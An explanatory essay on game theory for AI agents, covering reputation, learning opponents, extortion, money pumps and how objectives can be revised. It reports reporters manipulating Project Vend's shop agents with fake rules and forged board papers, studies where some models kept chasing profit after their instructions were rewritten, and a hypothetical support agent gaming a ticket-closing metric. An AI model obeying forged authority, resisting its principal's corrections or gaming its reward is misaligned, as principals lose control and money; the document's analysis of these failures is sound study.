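KataGo's objective had little to do with its defeats. It aimed to win, as its developer intended and everybody knew. Hiding that aim would not have stopped the attackers, who learned from its moves. A perfect player with the same objective could even publish every move in advance without becoming easier to beat, because both players in Go can see the whole position and so, unlike in the guard game, don't need to choose at random. KataGo lost because its strategy contained mistakes, and because freezing the strategy gave attackers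 time to find them. The defences all left the objective unchanged and changed the win rates by altering the strategy.

A business that uses an AI agent can make such mistakes harder to find by limiting how often outsiders can test the agent and by updating it regularly. This conflicts with letting a rival run a copy to check that the agent would really fight a price war, but that check needs much less access than a search for mistakes. The rival got good evidence about the price war from twenty staged entries, while training the separately trained cyclic attack to win 60% of games at a modest level of search took about 500 days of processor time.

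## Repeated play against opponents that learn

KataGo's attackers had time to find its mistakes because its strategy was frozen, which suggests an agent should keep changing how it plays. It can do this without changing its objective. A shipper that stops smuggling after a week of inspections wants the same things as before, but now expects more inspections. However, an opponent who knows how an agent learns can choose moves that influence what it learns. When the same parties meet many times, an agent may therefore do better by keeping one strategy.

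### Building a reputation

Suppose the monopolist operates in 100 towns and faces a different rival in each, one after another. As in the entry game, it earns 10 in a town if the rival stays out. If the rival enters, the monopolist earns 5 by sharing the market or 2 by fighting. Each rival sees what happened in the earlier towns.

If everyone knows that the business has no penalty for sharing, every rival enters. The business has no reason to fight in the last town, so the last rival enters. A fight in the 99th town would therefore deter nobody, so the 99th rival enters too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, and the business earns 500. Economists call this the chain store paradox because, despite this reasoning, a rival who had just watched 50 price wars would surely expect another.

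Wolitzky explains how a little doubt resolves the paradox in his MIT lecture notes, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024). Suppose the rivals think there is a 1% chance that the business has the penalty and always fights. A business without the penalty then has a reason to fight early on, since sharing even once would reveal that it has no penalty. A rival with *n* towns left, including its own, stays out if the chance of a penalty is above (5/7)ⁿ. With 14 towns left this threshold is 0.9%, so the first 87 rivals stay out and the business earns at least 870, which is at least 370 more than it earned when rivals could see its objective.

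Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result about a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once. The opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that the player always takes the one action it would most like to commit to. If the player is patient enough, it earns almost as much in every Nash equilibrium as it would by making that commitment.

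The port that inspects cargo shows why. It gets 3 if it inspects and the shipper complies, 1 if it inspects and the shipper smuggles, and 2 in the equilibrium without commitment. Suppose it meets a new shipper each day, and the first shipper thinks there is a 1% chance that the port always inspects. A shipper smuggles only if it thinks the chance of an inspection is one half or less. If it smuggles and the port inspects, later shippers' estimate of the probability that the port always inspects at least doubles. An estimate that starts at 1% can double only six times without exceeding 100%, so a port that inspects every day meets at most six smugglers. If the first shipper had put the chance at one in a million, the limit would be nineteen.

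The port's guarantee depends on how patient it is, because the six smugglers may all come first. If the port values each day's payoff at 99% of the previous day's, they reduce its guaranteed average payoff from 3 to 2.88. At 90%, they reduce it to 2.06.

The port only has to convince others that it will inspect, not that it is committed to inspecting. Its objective stays the same, and it inspects because doing so serves that objective in the long run. The imaginary port that always inspects could also have an objective. *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey by Mailath and Samuelson (2013), points out that a player committed to one action is equivalent to one that gets a payoff of 1 whenever it takes that action and 0 otherwise. A player that only prefers the action within a single round might still give it up in one round to get better treatment in the next.

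### Patient opponents and noisy evidence

The guarantee can fail if the opponent is patient too. Mailath and Samuelson give an example with two long-lived players, A and B. A would like to commit to an action called Top. If B makes its best reply to Top, both players get 10. If B makes a second reply, B gets 9 and A loses 7. B thinks there is a 10% chance that A always plays Top, and a 10% chance that A is an "enforcer", who plays Top as long as B alternates between the two replies and punishes B forever if B deviates.

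B earns 9.5 on average by alternating. If it always chose its best reply, it would earn 10 against most kinds of A but at most 1 against the enforcer, for an average of no more than 9.1. So B keeps alternating, and A averages 1.5 instead of 10. A can't fix this by playing Top every round, because an enforcer would do the same. A short-term opponent would take the 10, since it won't be there for the punishment.

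Reputations can also fade when opponents see only noisy evidence of what the long-lived player did (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson 2003, *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*). In the paper's main example, a firm earns 2 from a trusting customer if it works hard and 3 if it doesn't. Suppose 90% of customers leave a good review after hard work and 60% after poor work. If customers are 99% sure that the firm always works hard, one bad review lowers their confidence to about 96% at worst. The firm can therefore occasionally do poor work with little damage to its reputation. But it does so repeatedly, and the reviews eventually reveal that it doesn't always work hard.

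Cripps and colleagues proved that a player can't keep a reputation forever in such conditions, unless the reputation is for something it would do in a single round anyway. The earlier guarantee still holds because it concerns the average payoff as seen from the start, and a patient player can earn close to its Stackelberg value for a very long time before its reputation wears out. Wolitzky describes two ways reputations can last: the player may occasionally be replaced by one of a different kind, so that opponents never become certain which kind they face, or opponents may remember only recent events. If opponents have short memories, a player can exploit them whenever its record is clean, then rebuild their trust and start again.

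### Learners that follow past results

Many programs don't reason about what kind of opponent they face. They simply favour whatever has worked best so far. The usual measure of their success is regret, the difference between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by taking the best single action in every round, given what its opponent actually did. If the opponent plays *aₜ* and the learner plays *bₜ* in round *t*, and the learner's payoff is *u*, then

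regret = max over *b* of Σ *u*(*aₜ*, *b*) − Σ *u*(*aₜ*, *bₜ*).

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a suitable fixed strategy earns an average payoff arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. They assume that the learner has no action it could always replace with some mix of its other actions without loss.

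Suppose the port now deals with one shipper that uses a no-regret algorithm. The port waves through a random 49% of shipments and inspects the rest. Smuggling then earns the shipper 0.02 less than complying, so each smuggled shipment adds 0.02 to the shipper's regret. If its total regret over a million shipments is at most 1,000, it can smuggle at most 50,000 of them, or 5%. Each smuggled shipment lowers the port's payoff by 2, so the port averages at least 3.39, not far below its Stackelberg value of 3.5.

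In a shorter game, the port needs a larger margin. Suppose the shipper's regret is at most 100 over 10,000 shipments. If the port waves cargo through 49% of the time, the shipper could smuggle half the time, and the port is guaranteed an average of only 2.49 per shipment. If the port waves cargo through 40% of the time, each smuggled shipment adds 0.2 to the shipper's regret, so the shipper smuggles at most 5% of the time and the port averages at least 3.3.

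The port would do worse if it used a no-regret algorithm itself. Since each inspection lowers its payoff by 1, it would learn to stop inspecting, the shipper would learn to smuggle, and the port would end up with a payoff of 2.

### Misleading a learner

The port can't do better than 3.5 in the long run by varying its strategy, because Deng and colleagues proved that a no-regret learner with only two actions never gives its opponent more than the Stackelberg value. For example, the port could inspect every shipment in the first half of the game and none in the second. A shipper that follows past results would keep complying almost to the end, because complying would still have the better record. The port would get 3 in the first half and 4 in the second, which averages 3.5.

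With three actions, an opponent can mislead many learners. The table, based on an example from Deng and colleagues, lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg value is 0. The leader would like to play Bottom and have the follower choose Right, but a follower who expects the leader to play Bottom more than half the time chooses Middle.

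Suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the best total so far. The learner soon settles on Left, which builds up a total of 5. After the switch, Left loses this total in about five rounds. Middle would now earn 1 a round, but its total is −500 after the first half. The learner therefore plays Right for almost all of the second half, and the leader averages about 1 a round over the whole game. Deng and colleagues showed that this kind of plan works against a broad class of common algorithms, including Multiplicative Weights.

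The learner ends with almost no regret, since no single action played throughout would have earned it more than about 0. But it could have gained almost 500 by playing Middle every time it played Right. Swap regret measures this missed gain by comparing what the learner earned with what it would have earned by consistently swapping one action for another. Deng and colleagues proved that if a learner's average swap regret shrinks towards zero, no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run.

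A learner also needs low swap regret to keep an opponent from earning more than its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a learning algorithm has a swap regret of *R* on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an opponent can earn *R*/2 more in total than its Stackelberg value would give it. Private information makes protection harder. A buyer whose payoffs depend on how much it privately values the goods needs a stronger rule than a separate algorithm without swap regret for each possible value.

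Even a learner protected by avoiding swap regret might do better to stop learning. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli show in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) that when both players avoid swap regret, at least one would do significantly better by switching to its fixed Stackelberg strategy in almost every game without a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

However, a player has to know how its opponent will respond to find that strategy. Brown and colleagues describe games in which a player without this knowledge can find its best commitment fairly quickly against an opponent that avoids swap regret. Against learners that choose actions by their total past payoffs, the number of rounds the player needs can grow exponentially with the number of actions. An agent that knows little about its opponent may therefore have to adapt before it commits to a strategy.

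The guarantee also weakens when the leader faces several learners, because they respond to each other as well as to the leader. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners each earn 1 if they make matching choices. The leader earns 1 if they match on the second option and nothing if they match on the first. If they settle on the first, neither has any regret, and the leader gets 0 although its Stackelberg value is 1. In another example, the leader averages −1/3, although even its worst equilibrium would give it 0. D'Andrea proved that a leader can still secure a lower value against learners that avoid swap regret. This value allows for the learners coordinating, as if through a shared signal, in the way that is worst for the leader.

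### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Regret is calculated as if the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more against any given move, so a no-regret learner ends up defecting even against an opponent who would have rewarded cooperation. A learner that notices how its opponent reacts can avoid this, but is then vulnerable to another kind of exploitation.

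*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes an extortion strategy. In the paper's example, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The extorter cooperates with a probability that depends only on what both players did in the previous round.

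| Previous round | Extorter's chance of cooperating next | Change from its previous move | Extorter's gain above 1, minus three times the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the opponent defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the extorter defected | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the extorter must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back, so the changes in the third column average zero. Each number in the last column is 26 times the one in the third, so the last column also averages zero. The extorter's average gain above 1 is therefore exactly three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

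An opponent who always defects gets 1, and so does the extorter. An opponent who always cooperates gets about 1.91, while the extorter gets 3.73, more than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation. An opponent who cares only about its own payoff and gradually adapts will therefore learn to cooperate fully. Press and Dyson call this extortion, but it is closer to demanding 80 out of 100 when dividing a sum, since the opponent still does better than under mutual defection. Two extorters who meet earn only 1 each, because each one's gain above 1 must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gain nothing.

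Press and Dyson noted that an opponent who understands what is happening faces something like a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and may refuse it. Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested this in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014) by matching people with computer programs for 60 rounds. The extorting programs outscored every human opponent, but earned less than programs that played generously. People refused to cooperate fully with the extorters, which reduced their own earnings and the extorters' even more.

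A preference for fairness can explain this. Each time the opponent gains 1, the extorter gains 3, so its lead grows by 2. If the opponent counts each unit of that lead as a loss of more than ½, it prefers to defect every time, and the extorter gets 1 instead of 3.73. An extorter that recognises this preference has to demand less. If the opponent counts each unit of the lead as a loss of 1, the extorter must keep its gain below twice the opponent's. When its gain is almost twice the opponent's, the extorter earns about 3.5 and the opponent about 2.25. The preference therefore raises the opponent's payoff from 1.91 to about 2.25 if the extorter adjusts, but lowers it to 1 if the extorter does not.

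People seem less willing to punish when punishment can't change their opponent's behavior. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment for 500 rounds and told participants they were playing a computer. Participants eventually cooperated about as much with extorting programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extorting programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. This suggests a stubborn strategy does best when opponents have time to learn and don't feel personally wronged by it.

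### How language models respond to an opponent's moves

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models on 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The models saw all previous moves and knew which round was the last. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated in the study's cooperation games.

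| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

GPT-5 Nano almost always defected. The two larger models adapted to their opponents' moves, though the game never gave them a new objective. They are no longer the newest models. Each larger model played only one trial per combination of game and opponent, so the percentages are rough.

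Such habits are predictable. An opponent who knew how Claude Opus 4.6 plays could cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when the model often still cooperates and can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro seems to play much like this. An older model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, cooperated after 22.2% of defections but only 14.3% of cooperative moves, so an opponent could gain by defecting.

But Claude Opus 4.6's habits would be a good defence against Press and Dyson's extorter. If the model kept cooperating at the rates in the table over a long game, the extorter would average only about 1.29 a round and the model about 1.10. The model would earn 0.81 less a round than if it always cooperated, but the extorter would lose three times as much and would do better to play fair.

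A new version of a model can cooperate much more or much less than the old one. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several versions. A business that upgrades its agent may therefore lose a reputation the old version earned, even if the agent's instructions and aims stay the same.

A known end point had a stronger effect in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026). Four models played 320 games in which each side could attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. With two agents, 65% of games ended in an attack when the agents didn't know how long the game would last, and every game did when they knew it would last ten periods. This fits the chain store reasoning but provides little evidence about learning, because when the length was unknown, most attacks came in the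 first period.

Longer games may favour language models. In a tournament against classic strategies, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that the models won more often, and by larger margins, as the number of rounds grew. It is less clear whether models adapt because they have worked out what kind of opponent they face. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a way to find out. After each sentence of a model's reasoning, the researchers estimate how likely the model thinks it is that its opponent always cooperates, and how likely the model is to defect.

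### Training an opponent

The models in these games could react to what they saw, but their training was finished. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) studied play against an opponent still in training. They used two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a very small model. They updated one copy, the learner, after every 20-round episode to increase its own payoff. They updated the other, the "shaper", only after every five episodes, so its reward reflected how its moves changed the learner. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes, but not the learner's internals.

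After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper at first cooperated often enough to keep the learner cooperating, then slowly cooperated less until it was taking almost everything. In chicken, the shaper quickly stopped swerving and the learner learned to give way. The results were similar whether the learner started out more cooperative or less. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past moves wasn't enough to produce the effect.

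The learner had the same objective throughout, and training was supposed to make it better at pursuing it. How the shaper used its influence depended on its own objective. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating, shaping helped both. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it valued mutual cooperation most. The learner's average payoff then rose to 2.86, compared with 1 when it played another ordinary learner.

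Larger models that can reason and talk may be harder to train in this way, or better at training others. But the learner could have avoided its losses even without a better model. It could have secured at least 1 a round in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, and about 0 in matching pennies by tossing a coin, so a simple no-regret rule would have protected it better than its training did. A business whose agent learns from its dealings could compare the agent's average payoff so far with what a safe fixed strategy guarantees, and switch to that strategy when the agent falls behind.

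## Agents whose objectives can be revised

The learner that lost to the shaper changed its strategy but kept the same objective. An objective can also change, if the principal rewrites it, the agent learns more about what the principal wants, or the other side persuades the agent to adopt a different one. Opponents can exploit fixed objectives in several ways, but this is a reason to avoid fixed objectives only if agents with revisable ones do better.

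### Sure losses from inconsistent preferences

As in the earlier camera swaps, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay $1 per swap to go from A to C to B and back to A, losing $3. Philosophers call this a money pump because a trader can repeat the cycle, and 100 cycles would cost the agent $300. No utility function could produce these choices, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

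An agent whose preferences are consistent at every moment can lose money in the same way if they change over time. Suppose it starts with camera A and values camera B at $10 more than A on Monday, but A at $10 more than B on Tuesday. The trader charges $9 for a swap on Monday and $9 to swap back on Tuesday, leaving the agent with camera A and $18 less. If the agent foresees the change, it can refuse Monday's swap, unless a day with camera B is worth $18 to it. To profit this way, the trader has to know when the agent's preferences will change, or be able to change them.

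Even an agent with a fixed, consistent utility function can suffer a sure loss if its probabilities are inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances of various movements in share prices. One model gave a 40% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other, though the first two add up to 78.33%. Someone betting against the model at those odds could buy $1 bets on the first two, sell it a $1 bet on the third, and keep about 3 cents whatever happened. Andrews and Sarkar placed no bets, but calculated that the average profit would range from 0.2% of the amount staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the profit tenfold, so an opponent who controls what an agent reads might be able to create inconsistencies and profit from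 them.

### Whether capable agents will maximise expected utility

Some researchers have used sure losses to predict what advanced AI will be like. The prediction relies on the mathematical result that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
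- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when the chance is low enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% of the gamble is the same.

The argument has two premises. The first is that a trader can lead any agent that breaks one of these conditions into a sure loss. The second is that developers and competition will remove this weakness from capable systems. Bales adds a third premise, which the argument needs to be useful, and rejects all three. The third is that knowing an agent maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

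The first premise fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest example is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some disaster, and would still pay a penny to avoid a 0.01% chance or any smaller one. The penny buys a little safety, so the loss isn't certain, though paying it may look foolish.

Completeness is more disputed. Suppose an agent prefers a camera to the same camera with a scratch, but can't rank either against a lens. It might swap the camera for the lens and then the lens for the scratched camera, ending up worse off without making a swap it disliked. It can prevent this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse, but its choices then depend on its history. If it had started with the lens, it could have accepted the scratched camera. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no money pump shows that advanced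 AI must have complete preferences. Bales suspects that one does succeed if the aim is only to model an AI system's behaviour, but leaves the matter open.

Bales disputes the second premise by pointing out that company boards face fierce competition and yet often decide by majority vote, which can produce a cycle. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards survive because a weakness does harm only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means. Removing the weakness also takes effort that developers could instead put into making the agent better at, say, understanding markets, and calculating expected utility over every detailed possibility would take an impossible amount of computing. Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation will probably push AI systems towards maximising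 expected utility, mostly in situations they often face, though not necessarily very close to it.

The third premise fails because, for any behaviour, there is a utility function that fits it. The agent that paid $3 to get its own camera back could have valued having A at noon, C at one o'clock, B at two and A again at three. To predict an agent's behaviour, we need to know something about what it is likely to value.

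A consistent, stable ranking protects an agent from willingly accepting a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off by that ranking, provided the agent applies the ranking to every trade and its probabilities are coherent. It doesn't protect the agent against a hard bargain, a threat, a lie about the goods, or an objective that leaves out something its principal cares about.

### Talking an agent out of its objective

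A trader who can persuade an agent to change its preferences doesn't have to wait for them to change. The camera is worth $1,000 to the shopper, so its owner could get at most $999 from the shopper's agent by hard bargaining, which leaves the shopper $1 better off. If the owner can convince the agent that the camera is worth $1,300 to the shopper, the agent will pay $1,299 and the shopper will lose $299. Persuasion can therefore leave a principal worse off than having no deal, which hard bargaining alone can't do.

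Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Under its written instructions, the model was to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees, talked it into numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. When one asked why it gave employees a 25% discount if they made up 99% of its customers, it agreed that this was a good point and announced a plan to end the discount codes. It was offering them again within days, and the shop lost money.

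In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, the number of free items fell by half, and weekly losses became rare. But the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop all the revenue from a sale instead of part of it. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many weaknesses.

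Wall Street Journal reporters then tested both versions, according to the newspaper's account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. One reporter spent more than 140 messages convincing the first version that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another cited a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told the agent it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. It cut every price to zero. The shop also gave away a PlayStation 5 and was soon more than $1,000 in debt. The second version, with its chief executive agent, held out until a reporter produced forged board papers suspending all profit-making. The two agents discussed the papers, accepted them, and made everything free again.

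A written objective can stay fixed while the agent stops acting on it, as happened in the shop, where nobody rewrote the instruction to make a profit. Anthropic suspects that the models' training to be helpful made them run the shop like a friend who wants to be nice. The forged papers caused a different failure, because the agents wrongly believed that the board had decided to stop charging. A loyal employee might also obey such a decision if it were genuine. The evidence is limited because dozens of people were trying to break the shop for fun, the company said the model had fewer guardrails than its ordinary products, and the models are now well behind the best.

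### How stable language models' preferences are

Later experiments suggest that models have become better at resisting ordinary pressure. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) reported that every agent it tested drifted from its assigned goal under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading part of that study with newer models. Each agent was instructed to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged it to cut emissions. Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted appreciably.

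The same models that withstood 30 rounds of hints were less reliable in other conditions. When they took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across tests. In another test, a single user message directly told the agent to minimise emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the original goal every time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched.

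Models' preferences don't seem to keep drifting as a conversation gets longer. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levels off and that reminding a model of its goal reduces it. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated conversations between personas and found that, by a strict measure, 1.9% to 6.4% of the personas changed their values, depending on the model. Argument can still have a large effect. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who reasoned step by step with a model changed its response 41% of the time, although both sides shifted less as the conversation went on.

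Two models with the same preferences may also differ in how easily a prompt can reverse those preferences. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) traces this difference largely to the preferences a model acquired in the first stage after its initial training on text. Asking an agent what it prefers now may therefore reveal little about what it will prefer after an opponent has tried to change its preferences.

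Cyclical preferences are becoming rarer as models become more capable. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between pairs of questions and then answered the ones they chose. The correlation between capability and the number of cycles was −0.67. Part of the reason is that some weaker models tended to pick whichever option was in a particular position, but the correlation was still −0.60 without the models that did this most. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' economic choices were largely transitive, but that economically irrelevant features could shift them.

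A shopper's agent also has to estimate what its principal would pay, and those estimates are less consistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes in flights, apartments or hotels. Each model estimated the most the person would pay for each item and, separately, how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If the person would pay $300 for one room and $250 for another, the second should be $50 cheaper to be as attractive. Every model gave at least some answers that no single set of dollar values could fit. The best fit missed by 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

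Each model clearly favoured opposite offers under the two kinds of question in some comparisons, from 2.1% to 12.5% depending on the model. A seller who controls how an agent sees its options could in principle use one kind of question to sell it a swap and then the other to sell it the reverse swap. But Ford and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, and an agent might notice the trick if both came in the same one.

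A utility function that fits a model's choices may also be a poor guide to what the model will work for. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted about 94% of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. In 51.2% of comparisons, judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for an outcome the model liked. That rate is indistinguishable from chance. When a model was told directly to try hard, its work won 76.8% of comparisons. A rival would therefore be unwise to treat a fitted utility function as proof that an agent will fight a price war.

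### When the written objective leaves something out

The strongest argument for revising an objective is that whoever wrote it may have got it wrong. Suppose a company rewards a customer-support agent for each ticket it closes. Solving a customer's problem is worth $10 to the company, while closing a ticket without solving the problem costs the company $5 in lost goodwill. In an hour, the agent can solve 6 problems or close 30 tickets with a standard reply.

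| What the agent does in an hour | Agent's score | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Solves 6 problems and closes the tickets | 6 | $60 |
| Closes 30 tickets without solving anything | 30 | −$150 |

A customer who knows the objective can exploit it further. The customer opens 20 tickets about one late parcel and offers to let the agent close each one in return for a $15 credit. The agent's score rises by 20, and the company loses $300. The customer doesn't have to threaten the agent, lie to it or change its mind.

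The company could count each closed ticket as $5 and subtract any credits the agent gives. The customer would then ask for $4.99 per ticket and still collect $99.80 on 20 tickets. Rewarding the agent for solved problems would be better, but somebody has to judge whether each problem was real and whether the agent solved it. Each correction may leave another gap that the company discovers only when someone uses it. If the customer takes $300 a day, a company that reviews the objective every week loses at most $2,100 before it can close the gap, while a company that has bound itself never to change the objective keeps losing $300 a day.

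Hiding the objective would make this harder to exploit, but it wouldn't stop the agent from closing 30 tickets without solving them. A customer might still work out from a few conversations that the agent will pay to close a ticket.

### Learning the objective from the principal

An agent can treat its written objective as evidence of what its principal wants, instead of relying on the principal to find every gap in it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses a game between a person and an AI assistant. Both want to maximise the person's utility, but the assistant has to infer it from the person's choices. The assistant can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person decide.

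Suppose the support agent is considering an unusual refund and thinks the company is equally likely to value it at $30 or at −$50. Issuing the refund is worth ½ × 30 − ½ × 50 = −$10 on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the agent asks a manager who always judges correctly, the refund goes ahead only when it is worth $30, so asking is worth ½ × 30 = $15 on average. The agent should ask as long as doing so takes less than $15 of the manager's time.

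Acting can be worth more than asking if the agent is nearly certain and the manager makes mistakes. If the refund has a 99% chance of being worth $30 and a 1% chance of losing $50, and the manager decides wrongly 10% of the time, acting is worth $29.20 on average and asking is worth $26.68. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the agent will always accept supervision from a person who judges perfectly. If the person makes mistakes, the agent will accept supervision only if it takes account of its uncertainty about what the person wants.

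People may also have no settled preference for the agent to learn. A manager who cares about both speed and courtesy may be unable to rank a quick, blunt reply against a slow, kind one. If the agent requires an answer, the manager may choose differently each time, and the inconsistency looks like carelessness. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say they can't compare two options, and having the agent keep several utility functions instead of fitting all the answers to one.

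They also find that the person has no reason to mislead the assistant, because the assistant is trying to serve that person, whereas a customer or a rival does. Their example is a shop assistant deciding whether to refund a customer who says a product is defective. The customer may be lying, and sending the product back for inspection costs €2. For a €10 product, inspection is worthwhile if it always catches liars and more than 20% of claims are false.

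Lies about what the principal wants are more dangerous, because they can affect every later decision. Suppose the camera agent receives a message, apparently from the shopper, that raises the limit to $1,500. The shopper makes such a change in 2% of purchases, and always sends a message. In 5% of the others, somebody forges one. The probability that the message is genuine is then

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29%.

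An agent that believes every message saying the shopper has changed the limit will usually be wrong. If a secure channel reduces successful forgeries to 0.1%, the probability that such a message is genuine rises to about 95%. An agent with a fixed objective could ignore the message, but it would also ignore a shopper who really had changed the limit. The forged board papers in the vending experiment worked because the agents had no reliable way to tell their principal's instructions from a customer's.

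An agent that keeps asking its principal also gives up most of its power to make threats. The rival in the entry game would enter, knowing that the owner would tell the agent to share the market.

### Fixing part of the objective

Intermediate designs are meant to keep some of the credibility of a fixed objective while allowing mistakes to be corrected. The table assumes that the agent actually follows its design.

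| Design | What the other side can change by persuasion | When the principal can correct the objective | What others can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed permanently | Nothing | Never | Any promise or threat the objective supports |
| Fixed within each dealing | Nothing until the dealing ends | Between dealings | Promises and threats that the agent must carry out before the dealing ends |
| Fixed limits around a flexible objective | Anything inside the limits | At any time, except for the limits | The agent's refusal to cross the limits |
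| Learned from the principal throughout | Whatever it can support with false evidence | At any time | Only what the principal would approve at the time |

An objective that stays fixed during each dealing suits a business that buys and sells often. A customer can't talk the agent into a new goal, and the company can close a gap such as the $15 credits before the next customer arrives. A threat is credible only if the dealing lasts until the agent would carry it out, so in the entry game the dealing must include the price war. Promises that extend over several dealings, such as a one-year guarantee, need a contract or a reputation to support them.

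The agent also has to adopt the revised objective. Menon and colleagues had models maximise profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their instructions to tell them to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although Claude did much better when it could reason at length first. Starting each dealing in a fresh conversation would probably help, since the old goal remained only in the record of the agent's earlier actions.

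Fixed limits work best outside the agent. If the payment software rejects any total above $1,000, the shopper won't pay more than the camera is worth, even if the camera's owner persuades the agent to offer more. In Project Vend, Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was to make the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But a limit has to cover every way the agent can give money away. The project's AI chief executive reduced discounts, then lost revenue through refunds and credits.

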